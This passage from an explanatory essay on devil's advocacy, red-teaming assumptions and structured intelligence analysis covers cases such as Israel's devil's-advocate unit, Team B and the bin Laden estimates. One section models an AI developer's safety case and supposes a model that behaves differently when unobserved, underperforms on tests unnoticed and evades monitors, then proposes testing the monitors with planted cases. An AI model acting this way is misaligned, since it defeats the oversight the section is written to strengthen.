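Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed. One unanimous group mentioned no facts, and its members stopped once they found that their preferences matched. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three favored different candidates.

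The improvement from 7 to 26 percent is only just statistically significant, and nearly three quarters of those groups still chose the wrong pilot. In an earlier hidden-profile experiment, in 1985, Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement, though their method of creating it did not work well. The 62 percent figure also needs some caution because the experimenters could not randomly assign people to favor the best candidate, and those who saw that candidate's merits early may have been better at the task.

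Longer and fuller discussion explained most of the benefit of disagreement. If so, an assigned critic who keeps the group talking should be able to provide some of that benefit. This fits the result of Waddell and his co-authors.

### What the experiments compared

Much of the apparent conflict in this research disappears once the comparisons are side by side.

| Experiment | Assigned critic compared with | What the researchers measured | Which did better |
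|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan | Consensus | Judges' ratings of assumptions and plans | Assigned critic |
| Waddell and colleagues | Free discussion | Quality of the decision | Assigned critic |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Genuine dissent with the same arguments | Number and quality of solutions | Genuine dissent |
| *Productive conflict in group decision making* | Genuine disagreement | One-sidedness of the search for information | Genuine disagreement |

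An assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a genuine one. Nemeth's injury case fits this pattern less neatly, because the devil's advocate made people's thinking more one-sided. But Nemeth was measuring thoughts, and a person who resents a critic and mentally rehearses the case for the original view can still make a better decision because of a fact that came up in the argument. None of these four experiments compared assigned and genuine critics on a problem with a known right answer, which is the comparison that would be most useful to an organization rating its own risks.

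Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, tested whether genuine dissent and a devil's advocate work together. Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a losing course of action. Participants privately decided how to divide money between two options, and the researchers then formed three-person groups whose members agreed or disagreed. Some groups of each kind had a devil's advocate. Over several decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both genuine disagreement and a devil's advocate.

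One plausible reading is that a devil's advocate gives people who already disagree an excuse to speak but can't replace them. If so, a devil's advocate would be of little help to an organization that appoints one because everybody agrees.

It would make sense to look for real disagreement before assigning anyone to imitate it. Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues found it by privately asking people for their preferences, and an organization can do the same with risk estimates. If one assessor puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in 1,000 and the rest put it at one in a million, the assessor with the higher estimate should argue for it. They also cite a 1993 study by Williams and Taormina in which groups that disagreed were less prone to underestimate risks.

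Sometimes a private poll won't find a dissenter, as on Kahneman's textbook team, where every estimate was far too low. An assigned critic is still worth having then, but should get enough time and access to find facts the group doesn't have.

### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model has no career or friendships to risk when it argues against a group. *Voice for the Voiceless* describes an experiment in Korea in which 96 people held online discussions in 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers told participants that the seniors would decide part of the junior's pay, and encouraged the seniors to prefer safe choices and the junior to prefer ambitious ones.

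Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. The AI was based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and posted a counterargument about every eight messages. In some groups it wrote all its own arguments, while in others the junior could secretly send it messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The juniors then rated their experience on a seven-point scale.

| Condition | How safe juniors felt speaking up | How marginalized juniors felt |
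|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.25 | 3.46 |
| AI made its own arguments | 4.08 | 2.92 |
| AI could pass on the junior's arguments | 3.17 | 4.42 |

Having the AI pass on the junior's views was meant to protect the junior, but it made things worse on both measures. Interviews suggest two reasons: some seniors paid little attention to the AI because it wasn't a person, and the juniors had to watch the group dismiss their opinions. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 24 juniors, divided between the two versions of the AI.

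The experiment cannot show whether the AI improved decisions, because neither task had a right answer. Across all conditions, 19 of the 24 groups chose the seniors' safe option in one task and 20 did so in the other. Newer models can argue better than GPT-4o, but better arguments may not help much if people ignore them because they came from an AI. Nemeth found a similar problem with human devil's advocates, and people know that a language model posting objections on a schedule has been assigned to object.

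A language model might therefore be more useful before a meeting. It could search a draft assessment for weak points, and a person who found one convincing could then raise it as a genuine objection. An AI developer that uses its own model this way has to consider that a fault in the model may also affect its criticism.

### The Israeli devil's-advocate unit

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli intelligence had assumed that Israel's neighbors would not attack as long as they had no hope of winning. After the war, Israeli military intelligence created a permanent unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, roughly means "the opposite is likely" in Aramaic. American intelligence agencies also tried to set up a devil's-advocacy program after the war. Marchio (2023) recounts this largely unknown effort in *Analytical Tradecraft*.

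The Israeli unit has sometimes been right when other analysts were wrong. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had such missiles. The devil's advocate had argued that reports showed it did. *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, cites this as a case where the unit made an impact, but its objection evidently didn't get the system turned on.

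The unit's next famous warning concerned Hamas, which governed Gaza. In September 2023, the prevailing Israeli assessment was that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the unit challenged this assessment four times in the weeks before October 7, according to an Israeli television report summarized in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The officer sent notes to senior military and political decision makers on September 21 and 26, and gave spoken warnings at a yearly strategic review on September 26 and at a September 27 debate attended by the head of military intelligence.

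The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because events were turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. On October 7 Hamas attacked southern Israel. The attackers killed at least 1,195 people and abducted 251.

The officer gave this account in a letter written on December 3, when it was already obvious which warnings had been right. But the officer describes two written notes that went to many people, who could contradict a false version. The argument, as reported, also included Hamas's motives and a rough time, but no place or method. It was a reason to raise the alert level, though nobody could have predicted from it that Hamas would break through the border in force.

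The officer seems to have believed the warning, and so resembles the advocate in Nemeth's experiment who was known to be sincere but still had less effect than a genuine dissenter. A single case is not enough to tell whether that is why the warning failed. It is also hard to judge the unit's record from its famous successes, because people are less likely to remember the times it argued for the opposite view and was wrong.

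Readers do have a sound reason to give less weight to the mere fact that a devil's advocate objects. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any month is 1 percent. A unit whose job is to object warns of an attack in 90 percent of the months when one is coming and in 50 percent of all other months. After a warning, the chance of an attack is:

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 percent

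Suppose an ordinary analyst warns in only 30 percent of the months when an attack is coming, but in 1 percent of the others. The same calculation gives 23 percent. The analyst misses most attacks, but each warning is much stronger evidence of one. The unit's warning can still deserve attention, but only for the evidence and reasoning it contains. An organization could reduce this problem by having its devil's advocate state, with each objection, how likely the advocate personally thinks it is to be right.

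Genuine dissent did no better in 2023. The US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) quotes an email from late September or early October in which a sergeant in Israeli military intelligence warned senior intelligence officers that a Hamas plan no longer existed "only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* partly blames a hierarchy that suppressed dissent and showed too little respect for women and junior staff. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, argues that the groupthink of 1973 had returned, even though Israel had spent decades studying that failure and had created the unit as a result.

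The way staff passed on their warnings may also have mattered. According to The Cipher Brief, they shared single-source reports without context, and a former head of the devil's-advocate unit holds that a strategic warning must draw on all available sources. The sergeant had evidence about what Hamas was preparing to do, while the head of the unit had an argument about why it would act soon and a way to reach the country's leaders. A single assessment combining the evidence and the argument would have been much harder to dismiss.

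## Red-teaming the assumptions behind an assessment

Red-teaming the assumptions behind a risk assessment means challenging the assessment's argument. AI developers normally use "red-teaming" for attacks on a model or computer system, such as attempts to trick a model into giving advice on weapons. Such an attack can show that a safeguard fails, but not whether the company was right to conclude from its safeguards that the risk is low.

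A developer can run thousands of attacks on its model without anyone questioning the argument it builds on the results. Attacks on a model are easier to organize than challenges to an argument. Testers know at once when an attack has worked, software can repeat it with variations, and engineers can often fix the fault without delaying a release. Someone challenging an argument needs the full draft and the evidence behind it. The argument's authors can nearly always dispute the objection, and if they accept it, the release may have to wait.

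Intelligence analysts have more practice at this, because much of their work is arguing from incomplete evidence. The British *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) treats red teaming as a remedy for biased thinking, with no computer system involved. The terms vary, though. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) uses "red team analysis" to mean working out how an adversary would see a situation, and "Team B" to mean two groups analyzing the same problem from opposing assumptions. The name "Team B" comes from a 1976 exercise that went badly.

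### The key assumptions check

Before the Iraq war of 2003, American analysts wrongly believed that Iraq was continuing its programs for weapons of mass destruction. *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (2008), by the American research institute RAND, quotes a government commission's conclusion that they had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". The key assumptions check is meant to expose such assumptions early, and analysts can do it on their own assessments. It is one of the primer's 12 structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods that intelligence agencies teach to expose and test analysts' reasoning.

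*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a similar method that RAND developed for the US Army. It gives more guidance on how to find assumptions and what to do about weak ones. The two methods combine into five steps.

1. Write out the conclusion. *Key Assumptions Check*, a summary of the technique, recommends putting it where everyone can see it. The conclusion should cover a definite period, because almost any assumption will fail eventually.
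2. List every premise the conclusion needs, including the unstated ones. Dewar and colleagues looked for choices in a plan and asked what the world would have to be like for each choice to be right. Another clue is a plan with no discussion of what to do if something fails. In one Army plan they found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated.
3. Mark the load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would change the conclusion. The term comes from a later book, Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). The Army expected to fight alongside other countries' forces, but its plan would have worked without them. If its long-range weapons turned out to be ineffective, the plan would have been in serious trouble. Of the nine assumptions that Dewar and colleagues printed as examples, only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing.
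4. Ask what could make each one false. Insiders are better at finding assumptions, but Dewar and colleagues thought outsiders might be better at this step. They told 16 experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep and having to guess the Army's role. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The questions showed which changes the experts thought both possible and important.
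5. Name a sign that would show the assumption failing. It should be unambiguous and hard to fake. Shell, the oil company, was considering a gas platform that would pay off only if Europe went on limiting its purchases of Soviet gas. Its planners listed Soviet reformers whose rise would signal a change, among them Mikhail Gorbachev.

Assumption-based planning then calls for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case the assumption fails.

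American forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s show why the last step matters. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in a CIA history, analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1964 the analysts predicted 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. They had stated their assumption openly, writing that they did not expect the Soviets to try to match American numbers. They repeated this for four more years while raising their forecasts.

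The analysts could have agreed in 1964 to drop the assumption if the Soviets reached 700 missiles before 1970. The Soviets had nearly 700 by mid-1967 and were quickly adding more, so the sign would have appeared about three years early. The right sign is easy to choose in hindsight, but Garthoff points out that the analysts had a good reason for doubt at the time, because the United States also mainly wanted deterrence and had decided that it needed more than 1,000 missiles.

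Examples like these are weak evidence for the method, because nobody collects the assumptions that turned out to be true. Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing in the short term could prove a planning method effective. They considered theirs a success because planners found it useful, which is a much lower standard than a controlled test.

### One premise under several claims

Suppose an AI developer concludes that its new model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the next six months by acting against the company's wishes. The argument has four premises, and the catastrophe would be prevented if any one of them were true. The percentages are invented.

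| Premise | Evidence | Chance it is false if hidden misbehavior would be noticed | Chance it is false if hidden misbehavior would go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no tendency to cause serious harm | It behaved well in tests | 10% | 50% |
| The model lacks the skill to do serious damage | It scored low on difficult tasks | 10% | 50% |
| The model cannot reach critical systems | Engineers removed the connections | 10% | 10% |
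| Staff would stop a harmful action in time | They stopped every case they know of | 10% | 100% |

The company has considered only the first column of percentages. It multiplies 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 and gets a one in 10,000 chance that all four premises are false. The argument looks strong because it has four separate defenses.

Three of the four depend on the same unstated premise, that staff would notice hidden misbehavior. Good behavior in tests means little if the model behaves differently elsewhere and nobody can tell. A low score doesn't show a lack of skill if the model can underperform without the testers noticing. Staff can't stop an action they haven't noticed. The fourth, the missing connections, protects the company whether or not anyone is watching.

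If hidden misbehavior would go unnoticed, the chance that all four premises are false is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1, or one in 40. Let d be the chance that the shared premise is wrong. The overall chance is then:

P(all four false) = (1 − d) × 0.0001 + d × 0.025

| Chance that the shared premise is wrong | Chance that all four premises are false |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 390 |
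| 30% | 1 in 130 |

Even a 1 percent doubt more than triples the risk. At 10 percent, the risk is 26 times what the company calculated.

Reconsidering each premise on its own would not correct the error. If there is a 10 percent chance that the shared premise is false, the four premises have a 14, 14, 10 and 19 percent chance of being false. Multiplying those figures gives about one in 2,700, only a seventh of the true risk, because multiplication treats the failures as independent when three of the premises tend to fail together.

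The calculation also shows where more work would help. Suppose the company runs many more behavior tests of the same kind and cuts the first 10 percent in the table to 1 percent. With a 10 percent doubt about the shared premise, the overall risk falls only from one in 390 to one in 400. If the company instead makes the third premise ten times more reliable by removing connections it had missed, the risk falls to about one in 3,900. In RAND's terms, removing them is a hedging action because it limits the damage if the monitoring fails.

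The company can also test the shared premise directly. Staff could plant 100 disguised examples of misbehavior in the model's records and count how many the monitors find. If the monitors find all 100, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3 percent on the share they would miss. That limit applies only to misbehavior hidden about as well as the planted examples, and real misbehavior might be hidden better. Testing the monitors is still much better than assuming they work, since a developer can miss even real intrusions, as Anthropic did in 2026.

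### What a separate red team adds

The people who wrote the argument could find the shared premise themselves, but they may rely on the monitors every day and no longer think of them as an assumption. A separate red team is more likely to ask about the monitors, but it needs its own access to the evidence to find answers, because a draft contains only what its writers considered relevant. A red team that can read the monitoring records might discover that nobody has ever planted a test case.

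The red team should also reach a rival conclusion, much as the second group in a dialectical inquiry does. If it estimates one in 390 and the company estimates one in 10,000, managers have to choose between the two or explain the difference. A specific estimate also allows others to show that the red team is wrong.

Finally, the red team should put its critique in writing. In a meeting, the authors can answer an easier objection than the one somebody raised, and a senior person can win by speaking well. A written critique also lets people check later who was right.

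### Team B

In 1976 the US government tried competing analysis on its yearly estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The low missile forecasts of the 1960s had made many people suspicious of the official estimates. A board of outside advisers to the president thought the latest estimates were still too complacent and proposed that outsiders study the same data. CIA director William Colby rejected the idea, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it.

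Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* describes three outside teams. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied air defenses, and the third, which became known as Team B, studied what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve.

Two years later, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed how the exercise had worked, without judging whose estimates were correct. Its report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), supports the use of outside critics. The two technical teams had a real exchange with the government's analysts and made a constructive contribution. But the organizers chose the team on Soviet objectives from only one side of the debate, so the outcome was "predetermined". That team also spent much of its time criticizing old estimates, although the agreement was to write alternatives to parts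 of the new one. The intelligence agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents.

Later evidence contradicted Team B's findings. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the real number was 235. Team B had also argued that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1968 Soviet Defense Ministry study that found the country could not win, even if it struck first. According to the encyclopedia article *Team B*, Garthoff concluded that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong.

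| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Official estimate of 1957: Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| Official estimate of 1964: Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| Team B in 1976: Backfire bombers by early 1984 | Perhaps 500 | 235 |

Before Team B began, official analysts had at different times badly overestimated and badly underestimated the Soviet threat. Team B's sponsors remembered the recent underestimates and picked people who would correct them. By 1976 this was the wrong correction to make. *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argues that the CIA's own estimate already exaggerated the threat.

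Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the analytical faults Team B described, such as looking at each weapons program in isolation, still affect American assessments. That may well be true, but critics can be right that an argument is poor and still replace it with a worse conclusion. This is another reason to judge a red team's estimate separately from its objections.

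### The estimates on bin Laden's compound

In 2010 the CIA followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and began to suspect that Osama bin Laden lived there. The compound's lack of a telephone or internet connection fit that suspicion, but nobody had a photograph of bin Laden inside. Shortly before President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid the compound in spring 2011, Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had a small red team look for other explanations.

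According to published accounts, the CIA's lead analyst put the probability that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95 percent, and its deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60 percent. The lowest estimate from the red team was about 40 percent. Obama treated the odds as about even and later complained that such numbers disguised the uncertainty.

There was no obvious way to combine the estimates. The average of 95, 60 and 40 is 65 percent. But if each person had separate evidence, and each had started from even odds, the right method would be to multiply their odds of 19 to 1, 1.5 to 1 and 0.67 to 1, which gives 19 to 1, or 95 percent. Morell told Obama that the analysts differed because of their past experience, not because they had different information. If so, multiplying would count the same evidence three times, and something close to the average makes more sense.

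When analysts give different probabilities, it helps to know which premise they disagree about. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) recommends showing how a probability changes when an assumption does. Suppose two analysts agree that there is a 90 percent chance of finding bin Laden if a particular courier still works for him, and a 5 percent chance otherwise. One is 95 percent sure that the courier does, and the other only 40 percent. Their final estimates are 86 and 39 percent, although they disagree only about the courier. A president who knows this can ask for more evidence about the courier, but would not know to do so from the two final estimates alone.

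Leiter pointed out that even a 40 percent chance of finding bin Laden was far better than anything the government had had in ten years. If a raid was worth the risk at 40 percent, Obama didn't need to settle on a single number. Obama ordered the raid, and American forces found bin Laden and killed him. The higher estimates turned out closer, but one case can't show whose judgment was better, because things with a 40 percent chance happen often.

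### Guarding against a biased red team

Both red teams leaned toward the conclusion their task favored. People who thought estimates of the Soviet threat were too low set up Team B, and it produced higher ones. Leiter's team had to look for reasons why bin Laden might not be in the Abbottabad compound, and some of its members became less sure that he was. Their doubts may have been reasonable, but a reader can't tell from a probability estimate alone how much of the doubt came from the assignment.

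The Senate committee mainly recommended choosing experts with a broad range of views and supervising their procedures more strictly. For an AI developer, that would mean including both people who think the company exaggerates the danger and people who think the company ignores it. The committee also wanted estimates to set out disagreements openly, with the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind each view.

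A red team should also put its own conclusion through the key assumptions check. According to the Los Angeles Times, Team B claimed that the Soviets were working on a "stealthy" submarine even though it had found no evidence of one. Such a claim is hard to disprove if a lack of evidence doesn't count against it. Arguments about AI can go wrong in the same way when a developer takes a clean record as proof that its model is safe, while a red team takes the same record as proof that the model hides its misbehavior well. Before anyone plants test cases in the model's records, the two sides should agree on how many the monitors would have to miss or catch for each side to change its estimate.

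When a red team exaggerates a danger to avoid missing one, decision-makers can't tell how much of its estimate rests on evidence, and they may start discounting all of it. Garthoff describes Cold War intelligence officers who thought this was the safer error, because an overestimate would only lead to too much insurance. Senator Gary Hart, in a separate statement to the committee's review, saw value in worst-case analysis but wanted the president to also get a best judgment of what was likely. A red team can provide both by giving its best estimate and its worst case as separate numbers.

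## Tests of structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Team B and the bin Laden estimates are single cases, so they can't show whether a technique usually helps. Intelligence agencies could find out, because they make many judgments and later learn how some of them turned out, but they have mostly adopted techniques without testing them.

The attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken belief in Iraqi weapons programs put American intelligence agencies under pressure to change how they worked. A 2004 law required them to carry out alternative analysis, and a 2007 directive told analysts to use structured analytic techniques routinely. Britain and other allies made similar reforms. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) says that agencies adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible and seemed better than nothing. Training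 every analyst in the techniques also gave agencies something to show Congress, whether or not their analysts' judgments improved.

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer who did more than anyone to promote the techniques, noted in 2009 that no agency had the authority or resources to test them systematically. He was not sure tests were needed. In an email the next year, he wrote that he would be inclined to ignore any experiment that did not copy exactly how agencies used his best-known method, and to trust his common sense instead.

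### RAND's review of 63 publications

In 2016, RAND published *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a pilot study by Artner, Girven and Bruce to show how agencies could evaluate the techniques. The researchers read three sets of intelligence publications and noted which ones used a structured technique.

| Publications | Number read | Number using a technique |
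|---|---|---|
| Long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 on four topics | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 63 | 18 (29%) |

Ten years after the law, fewer than a third of these papers showed any sign of a structured technique. Some analysts may have used one without mentioning it, but the researchers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, because nearly all of them included a note on how the analysts had done the research.

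Papers that used a structured technique covered a wider range of outcomes than the others, which tended to predict only one, usually that current trends would continue. The papers that used a technique also separated assumptions from conclusions somewhat better, especially the few that included an explicit assumptions check.

The first of these findings is partly circular because ten of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios and so discussed alternatives by definition. The pilot did not examine accuracy, so it does not show whether the scenarios included what later happened, which would be more informative. Accuracy is a concern because, in two experiments published in 2005 by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and a co-author replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict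 which one will happen.

The pilot also cannot show that the techniques caused the differences. The techniques were not randomly assigned, and more careful analysts may have been more willing to use them. The papers that used them also all dealt mainly with open questions about the future, where alternatives come up naturally. Artner and colleagues said their sample was too small for firm conclusions and proposed larger reviews and controlled experiments, but the agencies did not fund a continuation.

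Analysts told RAND almost unanimously that many of their colleagues found the techniques too slow. But when Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency for his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, he found no significant link between time pressure and use of the techniques. One in three analysts never used them. Analysts were more likely to use them if they had training or thought the techniques valuable. A survey this small could miss a modest effect of time pressure, but the results suggest that more time alone would not change analysts' habits.

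### Brainstorming, devil's advocacy and a disputed method

Coulthart evaluated 12 core techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses. A 2023 review of the same three techniques found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but none for the analysis of competing hypotheses.

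The evidence for brainstorming depends on how people do it. Coulthart found that working face to face makes groups less creative. Other experiments show that five people who work alone and then pool their lists produce more ideas than five people talking together. This favors the silent writing in a pre-mortem. The earlier caution about genuine dissenters still applies to devil's advocacy.

In the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first, and supporting evidence adds nothing to an explanation's score.

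Heuer devised the method, and his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". An obvious problem with the scoring rule is that it ignores supporting evidence. Suppose that four pieces of evidence strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. Explanation B has almost no evidence either way, apart from one piece that mildly contradicts it, so it scores −1 and the method ranks it above A.

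Coulthart also concluded that weighing evidence well seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. This makes his endorsement of the method harder to understand, because its scoring rule counts only the evidence against a hypothesis.

Mandel and colleagues rejected Coulthart's favorable verdict on the method, arguing that the earlier experiments were small, often lacked a proper comparison group, and seldom measured accuracy. The results were also mixed. In a 2004 experiment by MITRE, the method reduced participants' tendency to favor evidence for what they already believed, but only among those who were not intelligence professionals. In a study from 2000, military analysts who used structured hypothesis testing did much better in one experiment and hardly any better in another.

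### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and his co-authors ran a more direct test with 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half had just taken a course in the analysis of competing hypotheses and had to use that technique. The other half could approach the problem however they liked and took the course after the experiment.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. They also had 12 clues, such as the man's age and languages, and knew how common each trait was in each tribe. Assuming the clues were independent, the researchers calculated from this information that the correct probabilities were 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent.

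The table shows how far, on average, the answers were from these probabilities. The rows for equal probabilities and population shares are calculations from the researchers' figures, not results from participants.

| Answers | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts using the taught method | 26 |
| Analysts using their own approach | 21 |
| All 50 analysts, with each person's answers adjusted to total 100% | 15 |
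| 25 percent for every tribe | 13.5 |
| The tribes' shares of the population, ignoring every clue | 9.5 |
| The average of all 50 analysts' adjusted answers | 9 |

The analysts who used the taught method were slightly less accurate than the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were much better at recognizing which clues were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the clues' actual value, compared with 0.17 in the other group. This did not make their final answers more accurate, perhaps because the method's scoring rule discards so much information.

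Much of the analysts' error came from giving probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have totaled 100 percent, but the average total was 177 percent among analysts who used the method and 154 percent among the rest. The researchers then corrected the answers by making the smallest changes that would bring each person's total to 100. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent became 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error across all the analysts by 35 percent. Averaging the 50 adjusted sets of answers brought the total reduction to 61 percent, and most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the answers of two or three people.

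These gains are less impressive than they sound, because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. Random answers drift toward 25 percent for each tribe, which is a reasonable guess here. Unlike averaging random numbers, averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, so the analysts as a group had some knowledge that their individual answers expressed badly. But a person who ignored all 12 clues and gave the population shares as the answer would have come about as close as the 50 analysts combined. That person would have named the wrong tribe as most likely, but the result shows how much accuracy an assessor can lose by neglecting base rates.

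Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence that varied in reliability, which addresses the possible objection that real evidence is less tidy than the evidence in other tests. The method did not help there either. A later review of six experiments concluded that the method has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. Although this literature is small and Mandel worked on much of it, including the review, the method's supporters have had decades to produce a clear success and have not done so.

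Dhami et al. (2019) point out that the method also goes wrong when one explanation was much more likely than another from the start, which matters especially for rare disasters. Suppose an alarm sounds at a chemical plant where 99 alarms in 100 come from faulty sensors. The sensor passed its last inspection, which counts against a fault, and nobody can smell gas, which counts against a leak. If the two clues are equally strong, the method gives a tie, but the clues cancel out and the chance of a leak is still 1 percent.

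### Correcting too far and adding noise

In 2018 Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock published a broader critique of structured techniques. They argued that most biases have an opposite. People can be overconfident or underconfident, and they can cling to an old view or abandon it too quickly. Training usually warns against only one of the two errors, so it may lead analysts to overcorrect and make the other.

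This worry matters because intelligence analysts are not reliably overconfident. Mandel and Alan Barnes checked more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian analysts and found underconfidence. An underconfident analyst might, for example, give a 70 percent chance to events that happen 85 percent of the time. A technique that makes such analysts doubt themselves would make their forecasts worse. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the bias by moving the forecasts closer to 0 or 100 percent.

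Organizations that rate their own risks tend to underestimate them, so they have a better reason to adjust their estimates in one direction, upward. But some will already be cautious, as Ireland's road planners were, and a pre-mortem could push a sound risk estimate too high. If an organization has a long enough record, it should check whether its past estimates were too high or too low before it chooses a correction.

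Chang and his co-authors also objected that a technique can add noise, meaning random differences between people who judge the same evidence. Breaking a judgment into many small ratings makes it look objective, but each rating is still a judgment that analysts may make differently.

An example from Mandel and colleagues shows how this happens. Three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence mildly contradict explanation A, which therefore scores −5. They also agree that three pieces contradict explanation B more strongly, but disagree about how strong a contradiction must be to score −2 instead of −1.

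| Analyst | Ratings against B | Score for A | Score for B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives −2 readily | −2, −2, −2 | −5 | −6 | A |
| In between | −2, −2, −1 | −5 | −5 | Tie |
| Seldom gives −2 | −1, −1, −1 | −5 | −3 | B |

The three analysts agree about the evidence but reach three different conclusions. (The paper swaps the first and last results.) Company risk matrices that score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 can have the same problem, since one manager may give a 3 where another would give a 4.

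### The case for a written trail

In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson replies that critics who focus on accuracy misunderstand what the techniques are for. In his view, they are valuable mainly because they make reasoning transparent and defensible. A commander who can see the assumptions, the evidence and the rejected alternatives can judge how far to trust an assessment. The record also lets reviewers later find where the reasoning went wrong.

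This is a fair point, and the three analysts' disagreement illustrates it. A reviewer with their tables could see within minutes that they differed only over when to give a −2. If they had reported only their conclusions, the reviewer might have assumed they disagreed about the facts.

But Gustafson also says that structured techniques reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, which is a claim about accuracy and needs evidence like any other such claim. He suggests that rigorous use of the techniques may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when French and German analysts did not, and that a lack of structure may explain the failure to foresee the fall of Kabul in 2021. American analysts were under the same directive in both years, so the directive alone can't explain the difference. Gustafson would need to show that analysts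 used the techniques more on Ukraine than on Afghanistan, and that this mattered more than differences in the intelligence they had.

An organization could keep the table of evidence and explanations, which leaves a written trail and seems to help people recognize useful evidence, but skip the step that adds up the scores. It would then need another way to turn the evidence into a probability, preferably one that starts from a base rate.

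### What the forecasting tournaments measured

In the early 2010s, American intelligence began to sponsor forecasting tournaments, in which researchers measured accuracy first and then looked for what improved it. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) explains the background. In earlier research, political experts had often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. The National Academy of Sciences then urged agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts, and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, responded with a competition.

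The tournaments used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

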